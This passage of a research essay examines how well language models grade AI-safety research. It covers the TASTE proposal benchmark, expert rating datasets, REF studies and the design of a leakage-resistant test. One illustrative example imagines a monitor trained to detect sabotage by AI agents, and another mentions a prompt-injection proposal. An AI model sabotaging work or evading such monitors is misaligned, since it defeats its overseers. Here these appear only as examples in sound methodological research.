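| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only with both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and the filter alone raised it only to 59%. The 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons, so its confidence interval runs from about 57% to 79% even if the comparisons were all independent.

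Discussion can correct simple mistakes. Claude Fable 5 analysed the transcripts and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. Other disagreements were harder to settle: 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, tractability and novelty. Averaging the discussion partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the discussion seems to have contributed something beyond averaging.

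Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement further, and Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy on the final benchmark at 77%. For many pairs, no researcher in the other discussion group had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal at random from that group and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement was about 70%.

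The 77% is a fair target for a model on these pairs, but it overstates how often safety researchers agree in general, because the pairs are ones that somebody found easy. It also depends heavily on three researchers, who supplied the correct answers for 79 of the 92 pairs, so a model whose judgments were good but different from theirs would score badly.

Baig and colleagues had a similar experience in a real selection meeting. In December 2025 they chose the two proposals they considered best from 40 generated by AI and entered them alongside human ones, without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

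### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released up to July 2026. Fable 5 had the highest accuracy, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. No scores for later models seem to be public yet.

The models scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of 52%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. If the 92 pairs were independent, a coin-flipper's score would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√92, or 5.2 percentage points. Among 19 independent coin-flippers, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. This comparison is rough, because different models tend to give similar answers and many pairs share a proposal, but Fable 5's first place is only weak evidence that it can judge safety proposals.

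Other results suggest that Fable 5 performs better than chance. Its accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it reached 69% when given those questions. That is more than three standard deviations above chance, but it is the best result from many combinations of models and conditions.

The instructions affected the ranking too. For the main results, each model had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, slightly above Fable 5, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. The order of the models in the main results is therefore a poor basis for choosing a grader.

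### Order, questions and importance

Some models were sensitive to which proposal they saw first. Swapping the order changed the stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points for the most sensitive model, but by only 4 for Fable 5. Models that changed their answers more tended to be less accurate (correlation -0.46), even though Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers across the two orders. Anyone using a model to compare papers in pairs should run each comparison in both orders.

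The models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal was meant to answer. Like the researchers, they were instructed to judge the idea itself. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% for other pairs. Five leading models averaged only 29% accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised their accuracy to 47%, which is near chance. The researchers agreed on 82% of these pairs.

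In the prompt-injection example, a model with this bias would favour whichever proposal responded more closely to the team's complaint, even if the other contained a better idea. Eighteen pairs are too few to measure the bias precisely. If the bias extends to finished papers, a grader could reward a paper for thoroughly answering an unimportant question.

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or newer. They compared each model's answers with its own overall preferences and with the researchers'. The table gives the range of correlations across the five models.

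| Model's rating | With the model's own preference | With the researchers' preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | -0.44 to -0.28 | -0.42 to -0.29 |
| Novelty | -0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

This is probably the most useful evidence so far on what transfers to grading safety research. The models preferred proposals they considered important, but their judgments of importance had little relation to the researchers' choices. Their novelty ratings matched those choices much better, although the models hardly used novelty in forming their preferences. Novelty is close to the REF's originality criterion, while importance here meant how much the results would matter for making advanced AI safer. This suggests that the models were better at judging novelty, a criterion safety shares with other research, than at judging importance for safety.

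The pattern needs testing on more pairs, because with 92 pairs that often share proposals, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2. If the pattern holds, a user might do better to ask a model which paper is newer than which is better, and leave the judgement of importance to people.

### What the benchmark leaves open

TASTE is well protected against leakage. Claude wrote the benchmark's proposals, so a model has no published ratings, citation counts or famous authors to recall. Users must also request access to the dataset. A small risk remains because Baig and colleagues selected proposals that resembled real Fellows projects. If some of those projects have since become papers, a later model could know how the ideas turned out, whereas the researchers judging the proposals had to assume the date was 1 February 2026.

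The benchmark may underrate models' ability to reject weak work. Before any researcher saw the proposals, Opus 4.6 had cut the 80 candidates for each question to the 20 it rated highest and had helped choose the final three. This removed the proposals that a model could easily recognise as poor, so a model that is good at rejecting the weakest papers in an ordinary set might still do badly on the benchmark.

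Commenters on the forum version of *TASTE* raised other objections. One pointed out that the researchers discussed their judgements while the models did not, and that the researchers' own agreement was near chance before discussion. One creator replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models perform worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did relatively little reasoning and had no web search. The researchers and the model may therefore not have had the chance to reach a considered opinion.

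People can also disagree about whether safety research reduces risk at all. In the comments, one reader objected that TASTE was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. The creator replied that the safety community would probably benefit more than capabilities research, but accepted that the method could help both. A grader could correctly assess the paper's originality and rigour without settling whether the work reduces risk.

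The biggest difference between TASTE and grading papers is that TASTE uses proposals, which have no results. A reader of a finished paper has to check whether the experiment worked, whether the analysis is sound and whether the conclusions are too strong. Models might be better at these checks than at choosing a research direction, because a paper supplies much of the evidence they need, but TASTE can't show whether they are.

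### Ratings of finished safety work

There seems to be no public set of finished AI-safety papers that safety researchers have rated for quality. ICLR posts reviewers' scores for the safety papers submitted to it, but a model may have seen those scores in training, and the reviewers assess the papers as contributions to machine learning.

Recall is also a problem with finished papers, because the model may have seen them in training. In the comments on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one researcher describes giving a model only a paper's title and authors and asking for as many details as it can remember. A model can guess a lot from a title, so the researcher suggests comparing the answer with guesses from a model too old to have seen the paper, which would help separate memory from good guessing.

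The closest thing to a rated set of AI-safety research is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It contains short texts that defend a position, and criticisms of them, on topics including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated how central, strong, correct and clear each criticism was, and gave it an overall score. The idea is that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree on whether an objection is good. Much safety writing, especially on forums, consists of arguments like these.

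The dataset, called LMCA, has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 criticisms (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). According to Epoch AI, the dataset isn't public, and a model's LMCA score is based on the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal model would score about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings are noisy. The best models still score well below that, but scores have been rising steadily, and the researchers loosely expect them to approach the ceiling around summer 2027.

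Opus 5 had the highest score on the wider index, in which LMCA counts for 60%, but it scored near chance in the main TASTE results. Judging whether an objection succeeds may be a different skill from judging which project is worth doing. TASTE is also too small to show that Opus 5 is bad at judging projects, especially since it scored 62% when asked for its own opinion.

Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written criticisms in LMCA were disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves were almost always strong. A grader could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a criticism, a problem that also affects graders of papers. One researcher, Emery Cooper, gave or contributed to nearly all the ratings, although four to six people independently rated a further check set of about 50 arguments.

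One of their examples shows how a plausible objection can mislead a model. The example is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because the premise only describes what she believes. Three experts rated the objection's strength between 0 and 0.1, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. The moral claim enters through the second premise, and all three experts gave full marks for strength to a criticism made on those grounds.

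### Models already in use on safety papers

People already use models to sort the safety literature. One newcomer to the field started with about 350 papers, found roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the ones it confidently classified as AI safety. The resulting database has nearly 4,000 papers, each with a summary and tags, so that a researcher or another model can find work on a particular method or dataset.

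Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and the computing power it needed. The database's creator advises against relying heavily on those scores, and nobody has compared them with expert ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read about 70% of the papers and Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest, so a difference between two papers' scores may partly reflect which model read them. The TASTE results are some evidence that novelty scores could be informative, but those results come from other models, which compared proposals in pairs instead of scoring papers one at a time.

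The conference tracker uses its model for a simpler task. DeepSeek V4 Flash reads each title and abstract, decides whether the paper is about AI safety, and assigns safety papers to one of 17 areas, such as interpretability or red-teaming. It also scores each one on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to the paper, so a poor paper entirely about safety could score higher than an excellent one that touches on it. The tracker publishes the model's reasoning for every paper, and a reader can check a topic label against the abstract in a minute or so. An expert would need much longer to check a quality score, and experts might disagree.

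## How the studies compare, and a test that would resist leakage

Nobody seems to have compared a grader's scores for finished AI-safety papers with unpublished ratings from safety experts. Each existing study meets only some of these conditions. The last column of the table lists reasons other than good judgement why a grader might agree with the ratings.

| Reference ratings | Who rated | Rated unit | Public before the training cutoff | What could identify the authors | Sample | Other explanations for agreement |
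| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thelwall's own articles | Their author | Article | No | Title and text | 51 | Recognising the published articles; one person's taste |
| Sheffield articles, Langfeldt and colleagues | Two colleagues and a REF team | Article | No | Text, with names removed | 58 | Reputation, which the reviewers also knew |
| Health and life-science articles, Thelwall and Mohammadi | Thelwall | Article | No | Title and abstract | 2,780 | Shortcuts shared by a non-specialist and a model |
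| REF articles, Thelwall | Panels | Department | Yes | Title and abstract | 107,212 | Topics, style or reputation of strong departments |
| Best and worst departments, Thelwall and Yaghi | Panels | Department | Yes | Title and abstract | Up to 200 per field | The same, with only a few departments per field |
| Environment statements, Kousha and colleagues | Panels | One statement per department | Yes | University named in the text | 1,872 | Recalled results; reputation |
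| Business journals, Thelwall | Compilers of journal lists | Journal | Yes | Title and abstract | 629 journals | Topics and style of leading journals |
| ICLR 2017 papers, Thelwall and Yaghi | Conference reviewers | Paper | Yes | Title or full text | 250 | Recalled scores; knowledge of later success |
| Unjournal papers, Klotzbücher and colleagues | Usually two paid experts | Paper | For some papers | PDF, possibly with names | 45 | Recalled ratings; authors' reputation |
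| TASTE proposals, Baig and colleagues | Safety researchers | Pair of proposals | No | Nothing, since Claude wrote them | 92 pairs | Chance; the personal taste of the raters |

The correlations from these studies aren't directly comparable. A grader that correlates at 0.28 with departmental averages could be better than one that correlates at 0.5 with one author's scores, because departmental averages hide most of the differences between papers.

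Few of the studies combine a large sample with private ratings. The study of health articles does, but one non-specialist rated all of them. A better test would use private ratings from several specialists on papers the model has never seen. It would also check whether reputation and style affect the scores, which can happen even when nothing has leaked.

### Defining quality and collecting ratings

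The first step is to decide what the grader should measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. It distinguishes the concept someone wants to measure from the criteria that stand in for it and from the resulting scores. Two of its questions are particularly useful here, one about what the criteria miss and the other about whose values they reflect.

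For AI-safety papers, experts could separately rate whether the results are right, how new they are, and how much they would reduce risk if the danger they address is real. The last question is conditional because safety researchers disagree about which dangers are real. Separate ratings would also show whether a grader is better at judging novelty than importance, as the TASTE results suggest. But even with clearly defined questions, experts could still be wrong, particularly about systems that don't exist yet.

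The researchers should then use a separate set of papers to choose the model version, the prompt and the number of runs, and keep these fixed for the test. If they tried 58 prompts on the test papers and reported the best one, they would overstate how well that prompt would do on other papers.

Several experts should rate each paper alone, without seeing the authors' names or using a language model, and note whether they recognise the paper. If they discuss it afterwards, the researchers should keep the ratings from before and after the discussion, because discussion can correct misreadings but also makes the ratings less independent. Nobody should publish the ratings or paste them into a chatbot whose provider may train on conversations.

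Averaging ratings from more experts per paper would reduce the noise in the reference ratings, just as averaging more runs reduces the noise in a grader's scores. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.3, their errors are independent, and the grader's scores correlate at 0.5 with the quality the experts are trying to judge. The grader's scores would then correlate at 0.27 with one expert's ratings, 0.34 with the average of two and 0.40 with the average of four. At around $400 per reading, roughly what The Unjournal pays, four readings of 100 papers would cost $160,000.

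Private ratings rule out direct recall of the scores. They don't prevent the experts and the model from sharing a preference for fashionable topics.

### Choosing the papers and running the grader

Every version of the papers, including preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, should be newer than the model's training cutoff. Developers sometimes train models further after the stated cutoff, so a gap of several months is safer. Saving a copy of an open-weight model before the papers appear is safer still, because nobody can update the copy.

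A random sample from a defined list, such as every safety preprint and forum post from a given quarter, would show how well the grader does on that kind of material. If the researchers chose only papers accepted by leading conferences, they would learn little about how the grader handles forum posts.

New papers can still come from well-known researchers working on well-known topics. A model trained on ten papers from a research group may recognise the group's eleventh by its method.

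The researchers must also turn off the grader's web search and other tools, and they should check its logs for tool calls. They must grade each paper in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. These steps prevent the model from looking up the authors, but not from recalling them.

### Asking the model what it recognises

In a separate session, the researchers should give the model the same text it graded, without names, and ask it to guess the authors, institution and venue. Asking in the grading session might let reputation affect the grades. They should also offer a choice of several real author lists, because models can often pick the right list when they can't produce it.

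If a model answers correctly about a paper newer than its cutoff, it probably inferred the answer. For example, it might guess that a paper testing several unreleased Claude models comes from Anthropic. Reputation could then still affect the score, even though the model hasn't memorised the paper.

The next step is to compare the grader's agreement with the experts on recognised and unrecognised papers. Higher agreement on recognised papers would be a warning sign, but those papers may just be easier to grade. Equal agreement would be reassuring, though a model can associate a topic with prestige without being able to name anyone who works on it.

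Recognition might also raise scores without improving agreement. The measure used in *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* could detect this. It converts both sets of scores to percentile ranks within each field, then subtracts the reference rank from ChatGPT's. If recognised safety papers gained ten places out of 100 on average while unrecognised ones lost ten, the grader would be scoring recognised papers higher either because it recognised them or because they had merits the experts had missed.

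### Comparing papers from the same institution

A grader could do well across institutions just by giving higher scores to papers from leading laboratories. To check for this, the researchers can subtract each institution's average score from the scores of its papers, do the same with the experts' ratings, and correlate the remainders. In the notation used for REF departments, this estimates the grader's correlation with e, the part of quality that departmental averages can't show.

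This needs several papers from each institution. If 100 papers came from 20 institutions, a within-institution correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.57, only slightly wider than without the adjustment. Independent researchers would need their own group, and the test would need a rule, fixed in advance, for papers with authors from several institutions.

A lower correlation within institutions than across them doesn't prove bias, since some laboratories may really do better work. A high correlation within institutions could still reflect the fame of individual researchers, because a laboratory's best-known researcher may also write its best papers.

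### Swapping names

In the next check, the grader scores each paper three times, once with a famous institution's name, once with an obscure institution's name, and once with no institution named. Random assignment isn't necessary because every paper appears in all three versions. The research stays the same, so any consistent difference in scores must come from the names.

Such comparisons are precise because each paper serves as its own control. If the difference in score between two versions of a paper has a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, 100 papers would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.06 stars.

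The researchers would also have to change acknowledgements, links to code and phrases such as "our earlier work". Some swaps would be implausible. For example, a model may doubt, perhaps reasonably, that a named author with no employer ran an experiment that needed thousands of chips. Name swaps also don't measure any advantage a paper gets from its topic or style, and they may fail if the model recognises the real authors.

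### Invented papers as a control

A model has nothing to recall about an invented paper, but ChatGPT can still "hallucinate detailed evaluations of non-existent papers", according to the description of a January 2025 talk, *Using Large Language Models for Research Evaluation in the REF* (Thelwall, 2025). So a detailed report is not evidence that the grader knows anything about the paper.

Invented papers would also provide a baseline for the recognition questions. If the model attributes 15% of them to Berkeley, some of its correct "Berkeley" answers for real papers are probably lucky guesses.

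The most useful invented papers would come in pairs that differ in one respect. For example, in one version a team trains a monitor to detect sabotage by AI agents and tests it on new kinds of sabotage. In the other, the team tests the monitor on its training examples. Both versions report a 95% detection rate and draw the same conclusions. A grader that judges rigour should score the first version higher. It couldn't use memory or reputation to tell them apart, because both have the same topic, style and invented authors.

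The sound versions are needed to catch false alarms, because a model that reports errors in almost every article would also appear to detect almost every planted flaw. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open-weight models whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all of them. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, and both were too complex to be sure about.

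People, or at least a model from a different family than the grader, should write the invented papers, because models may give higher scores to text from their own family. The control tests judgements of soundness, not importance, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than those real authors miss.

### Reporting human agreement

Researchers should report a grader's correlation with the expert ratings alongside the experts' agreement with one another, calculated on the same papers. With four experts per paper, they can leave one out and correlate that person's ratings with the average of the other three. They then correlate the grader's scores with the same average, and repeat both steps for each expert in turn. This way, the grader and the experts are compared against equally noisy ratings.

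The benchmark matters because the gap between models and people varies between tasks. GPT-5 Pro agreed with The Unjournal's evaluators about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), by contrast, two panels that scored the same proposals agreed with each other about twice as strongly as the models agreed with the panels' average scores. Only 26 proposals had scores from two panels, so that ratio is rough.

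Agreement between the model and the experts would not show that either is right, because both could overrate the same line of research.

### How many papers the test needs

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n papers. With 100 papers and a correlation of 0.40, z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.102. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.225 and 0.623, which convert back to correlations of 0.22 and 0.55. The interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider.

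A result of 0.40 from 100 papers would therefore show that the grader does better than chance, but not that it beats one whose true correlation is 0.30. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of papers required is

n = 3 + 2(1 − c) × ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂))².

Here z₁ and z₂ are the transformed correlations, 0.424 and 0.310, and c is the correlation between their sampling errors. If the graders score different papers, c is zero. If they score the same papers and their scores correlate at s,

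c = [s(1 − r₁² − r₂²) − ½r₁r₂(1 − r₁² − r₂² − s²)] / [(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

| Comparison of 0.40 with 0.30 | Papers needed |
| --- | --- |
| Two graders, different papers | About 1,210 for each grader |
| Two graders, same papers, scores correlate at 0.5 | About 660 |
| Two graders, same papers, scores correlate at 0.8 | About 270 |
| Two graders, same papers, scores correlate at 0.9 | About 140 |

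Testing both graders on the same papers helps because both are compared with the same noisy expert ratings, and much of that noise cancels out when we compare the graders. The more alike the graders are, the more of it cancels. Running the same model more times can't substitute for adding papers, since 30 runs on 100 papers produce 3,000 scores but still cover only 100 papers.

With a fixed number of expert readings, it's better to add papers than experts per paper, as long as each paper has at least two experts. In the earlier example, 400 readings could cover 100 papers with four experts each or 200 papers with two. If we knew the experts' reliability exactly, the interval for the grader's correlation with quality would be about 0.28 to 0.70 with 100 papers and 0.31 to 0.67 with 200. Having only one expert per paper would give no estimate of human agreement.

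The recognition check needs far more papers than the name swap. If the model recognised 50 of 100 papers, and its true correlation with the experts was 0.40 for those and zero for the rest, the test would detect the difference only about 54% of the time. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.50 from one of 0.30 would take about 276 papers in each group. A 100-paper test that found no significant difference between recognised and unrecognised papers would be very weak evidence against leakage.

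### Estimating the effects together

Running each check separately wastes information and can confuse one effect with another. For example, recognised papers may also be better, and some experts are stricter than others. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates such effects together. It applies whenever people and language models grade the same items.

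In their model, each grade comes from a hidden continuous value, φ. Leaving out a term for which system wrote the answer,

φ = overall average + grader effect + item effect + grader-by-item effect.

The grader effect measures how generous a grader is, and the item effect measures how well an item scores with everyone. The grader-by-item effect captures a grader's particular reaction to a particular item. Cutpoints divide the hidden scale into grades, with

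ln(P(grade ≤ j) / P(grade > j)) = cⱼ − φ.

If the cutpoint between 3* and 4* is 1 and a paper's φ is 0, the paper has a 27% chance of a 4*. If recognition adds 0.5 to φ, the chance rises to 38%.

The statistical model puts graders in two groups, people and AI models. It estimates an average for each group and pulls each grader's estimate towards that average, especially for graders who have scored few items. This suits a test in which each expert reads only some of the papers.

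Dubois and colleagues apply their model to graded answers, using simulated data, so their examples show how the method works and don't measure bias in any real grader. To adapt it to safety papers, let qᵢ be the quality of paper i as the experts see it, centred on zero. For expert j,

φ = aⱼ + qᵢ,

and for the LLM grader,

φ = a + λqᵢ + γRᵢ + θRᵢqᵢ + δNᵢ.

Here a and aⱼ measure generosity. Rᵢ is 1 if the model recognised the paper, and Nᵢ is 1 if it saw the paper under a famous institution's name. The other terms answer separate questions:

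- λ measures how strongly the grader responds to quality on papers it doesn't recognise. If it is zero, the grader doesn't separate good papers from bad ones there.
- γ is the bonus that recognised papers receive regardless of quality.
- θ is the extra response to quality on recognised papers, where leakage of the experts' verdicts would show up.
- δ is the effect of the famous name.

If λ is 0.2 and θ is 0.6, the grader would respond four times as strongly to quality when it recognises a paper, so its overall correlation would be a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar work. Unlike the original, this adaptation multiplies unknown quantities together, but the same Bayesian approach can fit it.

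The name swap makes δ a fairly direct measure of cause and effect, but γ and θ could also reflect real differences between recognised and unrecognised papers. If the experts favour famous authors too, qᵢ will partly reflect fame. The statistical model may also need a term for research area, since Kousha and Thelwall cite evidence that AI models score some machine-learning topics higher than others, and that the favoured topics differ between models. With 100 papers, the estimate of θ would be very uncertain, though the statistical model would quantify that uncertainty.

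It can also explain disagreement. In one simulated example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero but rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues adjusted for how generously each grader rated overall. The same calculation on The Unjournal's ratings could show how much GPT-5 Pro's higher average ratings lowered its alpha for overall quality. Repeated runs can separate random variation in a model's ratings from its stable assessment of a paper, but experts usually rate a paper only once, so their slips can't be separated from their considered opinions.

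### What REF 2029 could test

The next REF will produce a large new set of expert ratings. Under the REF 2029 timetable, submissions are due by 24 November 2028, results are planned for December 2029, and publication of the submitted data is planned for 2030. REF 2029 (2025) limits outputs to work that first became public between 1 January 2021 and 31 December 2028.

No model trained before December 2029 can have learned the published results. But outsiders won't have the official list of outputs until after those results appear. They could ask universities for their lists and record a grader's scores in advance. Or they could save an open-weight model before the results come out and run it in 2030 with search off.

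Old results could still leak, because departments that did well in 2021 will often do well again in 2029. If departmental averages correlate at 0.8 between the two exercises, a grader that had memorised the 2021 averages would correlate at 0.8 with the 2029 averages without reading a paper. A fairer test would check whether the grader's scores predict the 2029 results after controlling for the 2021 results. In this example, a grader whose departmental averages correlated at 0.90 with the 2021 results and 0.72 with the 2029 results would have a partial correlation of zero.

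The most valuable test would take place before publication, while the panels' grades for individual outputs still exist. The funding bodies could run saved models inside a secure system and release only the correlations. The computing panel assessed 7,303 outputs in REF2021, and a similar number would be ample to distinguish a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.30 and to compare articles within departments. REF 2029 (2026) confirmed in November that all four main panels now share criteria and quality definitions, so the same grading prompt could serve every field. This would make the test simpler to set up than in 2021.

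The funders have reason to want such a test. Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026) quotes Catriona Firth of Research England as saying the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI, given the money at stake. She added that the exercise after 2029 would not adopt anything "completely radical and different" until the funders had tested it. A trial alongside the human panels would provide evidence without affecting anyone's grant.

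AI use by universities could complicate the results. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector* quotes Tom Crick, a co-author of the report, on the "current disparate use of these tools". If a university used a model to choose which papers to submit, the papers that the model rated lowest would be missing, which would tend to lower a similar grader's correlation with the panel. If panel members consulted a model, the correlation would probably rise.

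Relatively few of the outputs will be AI-safety papers, and those will all come through UK universities. Even a secure test on individual grades would not cover these papers' value for reducing risk, which would need a separate set of expert ratings.
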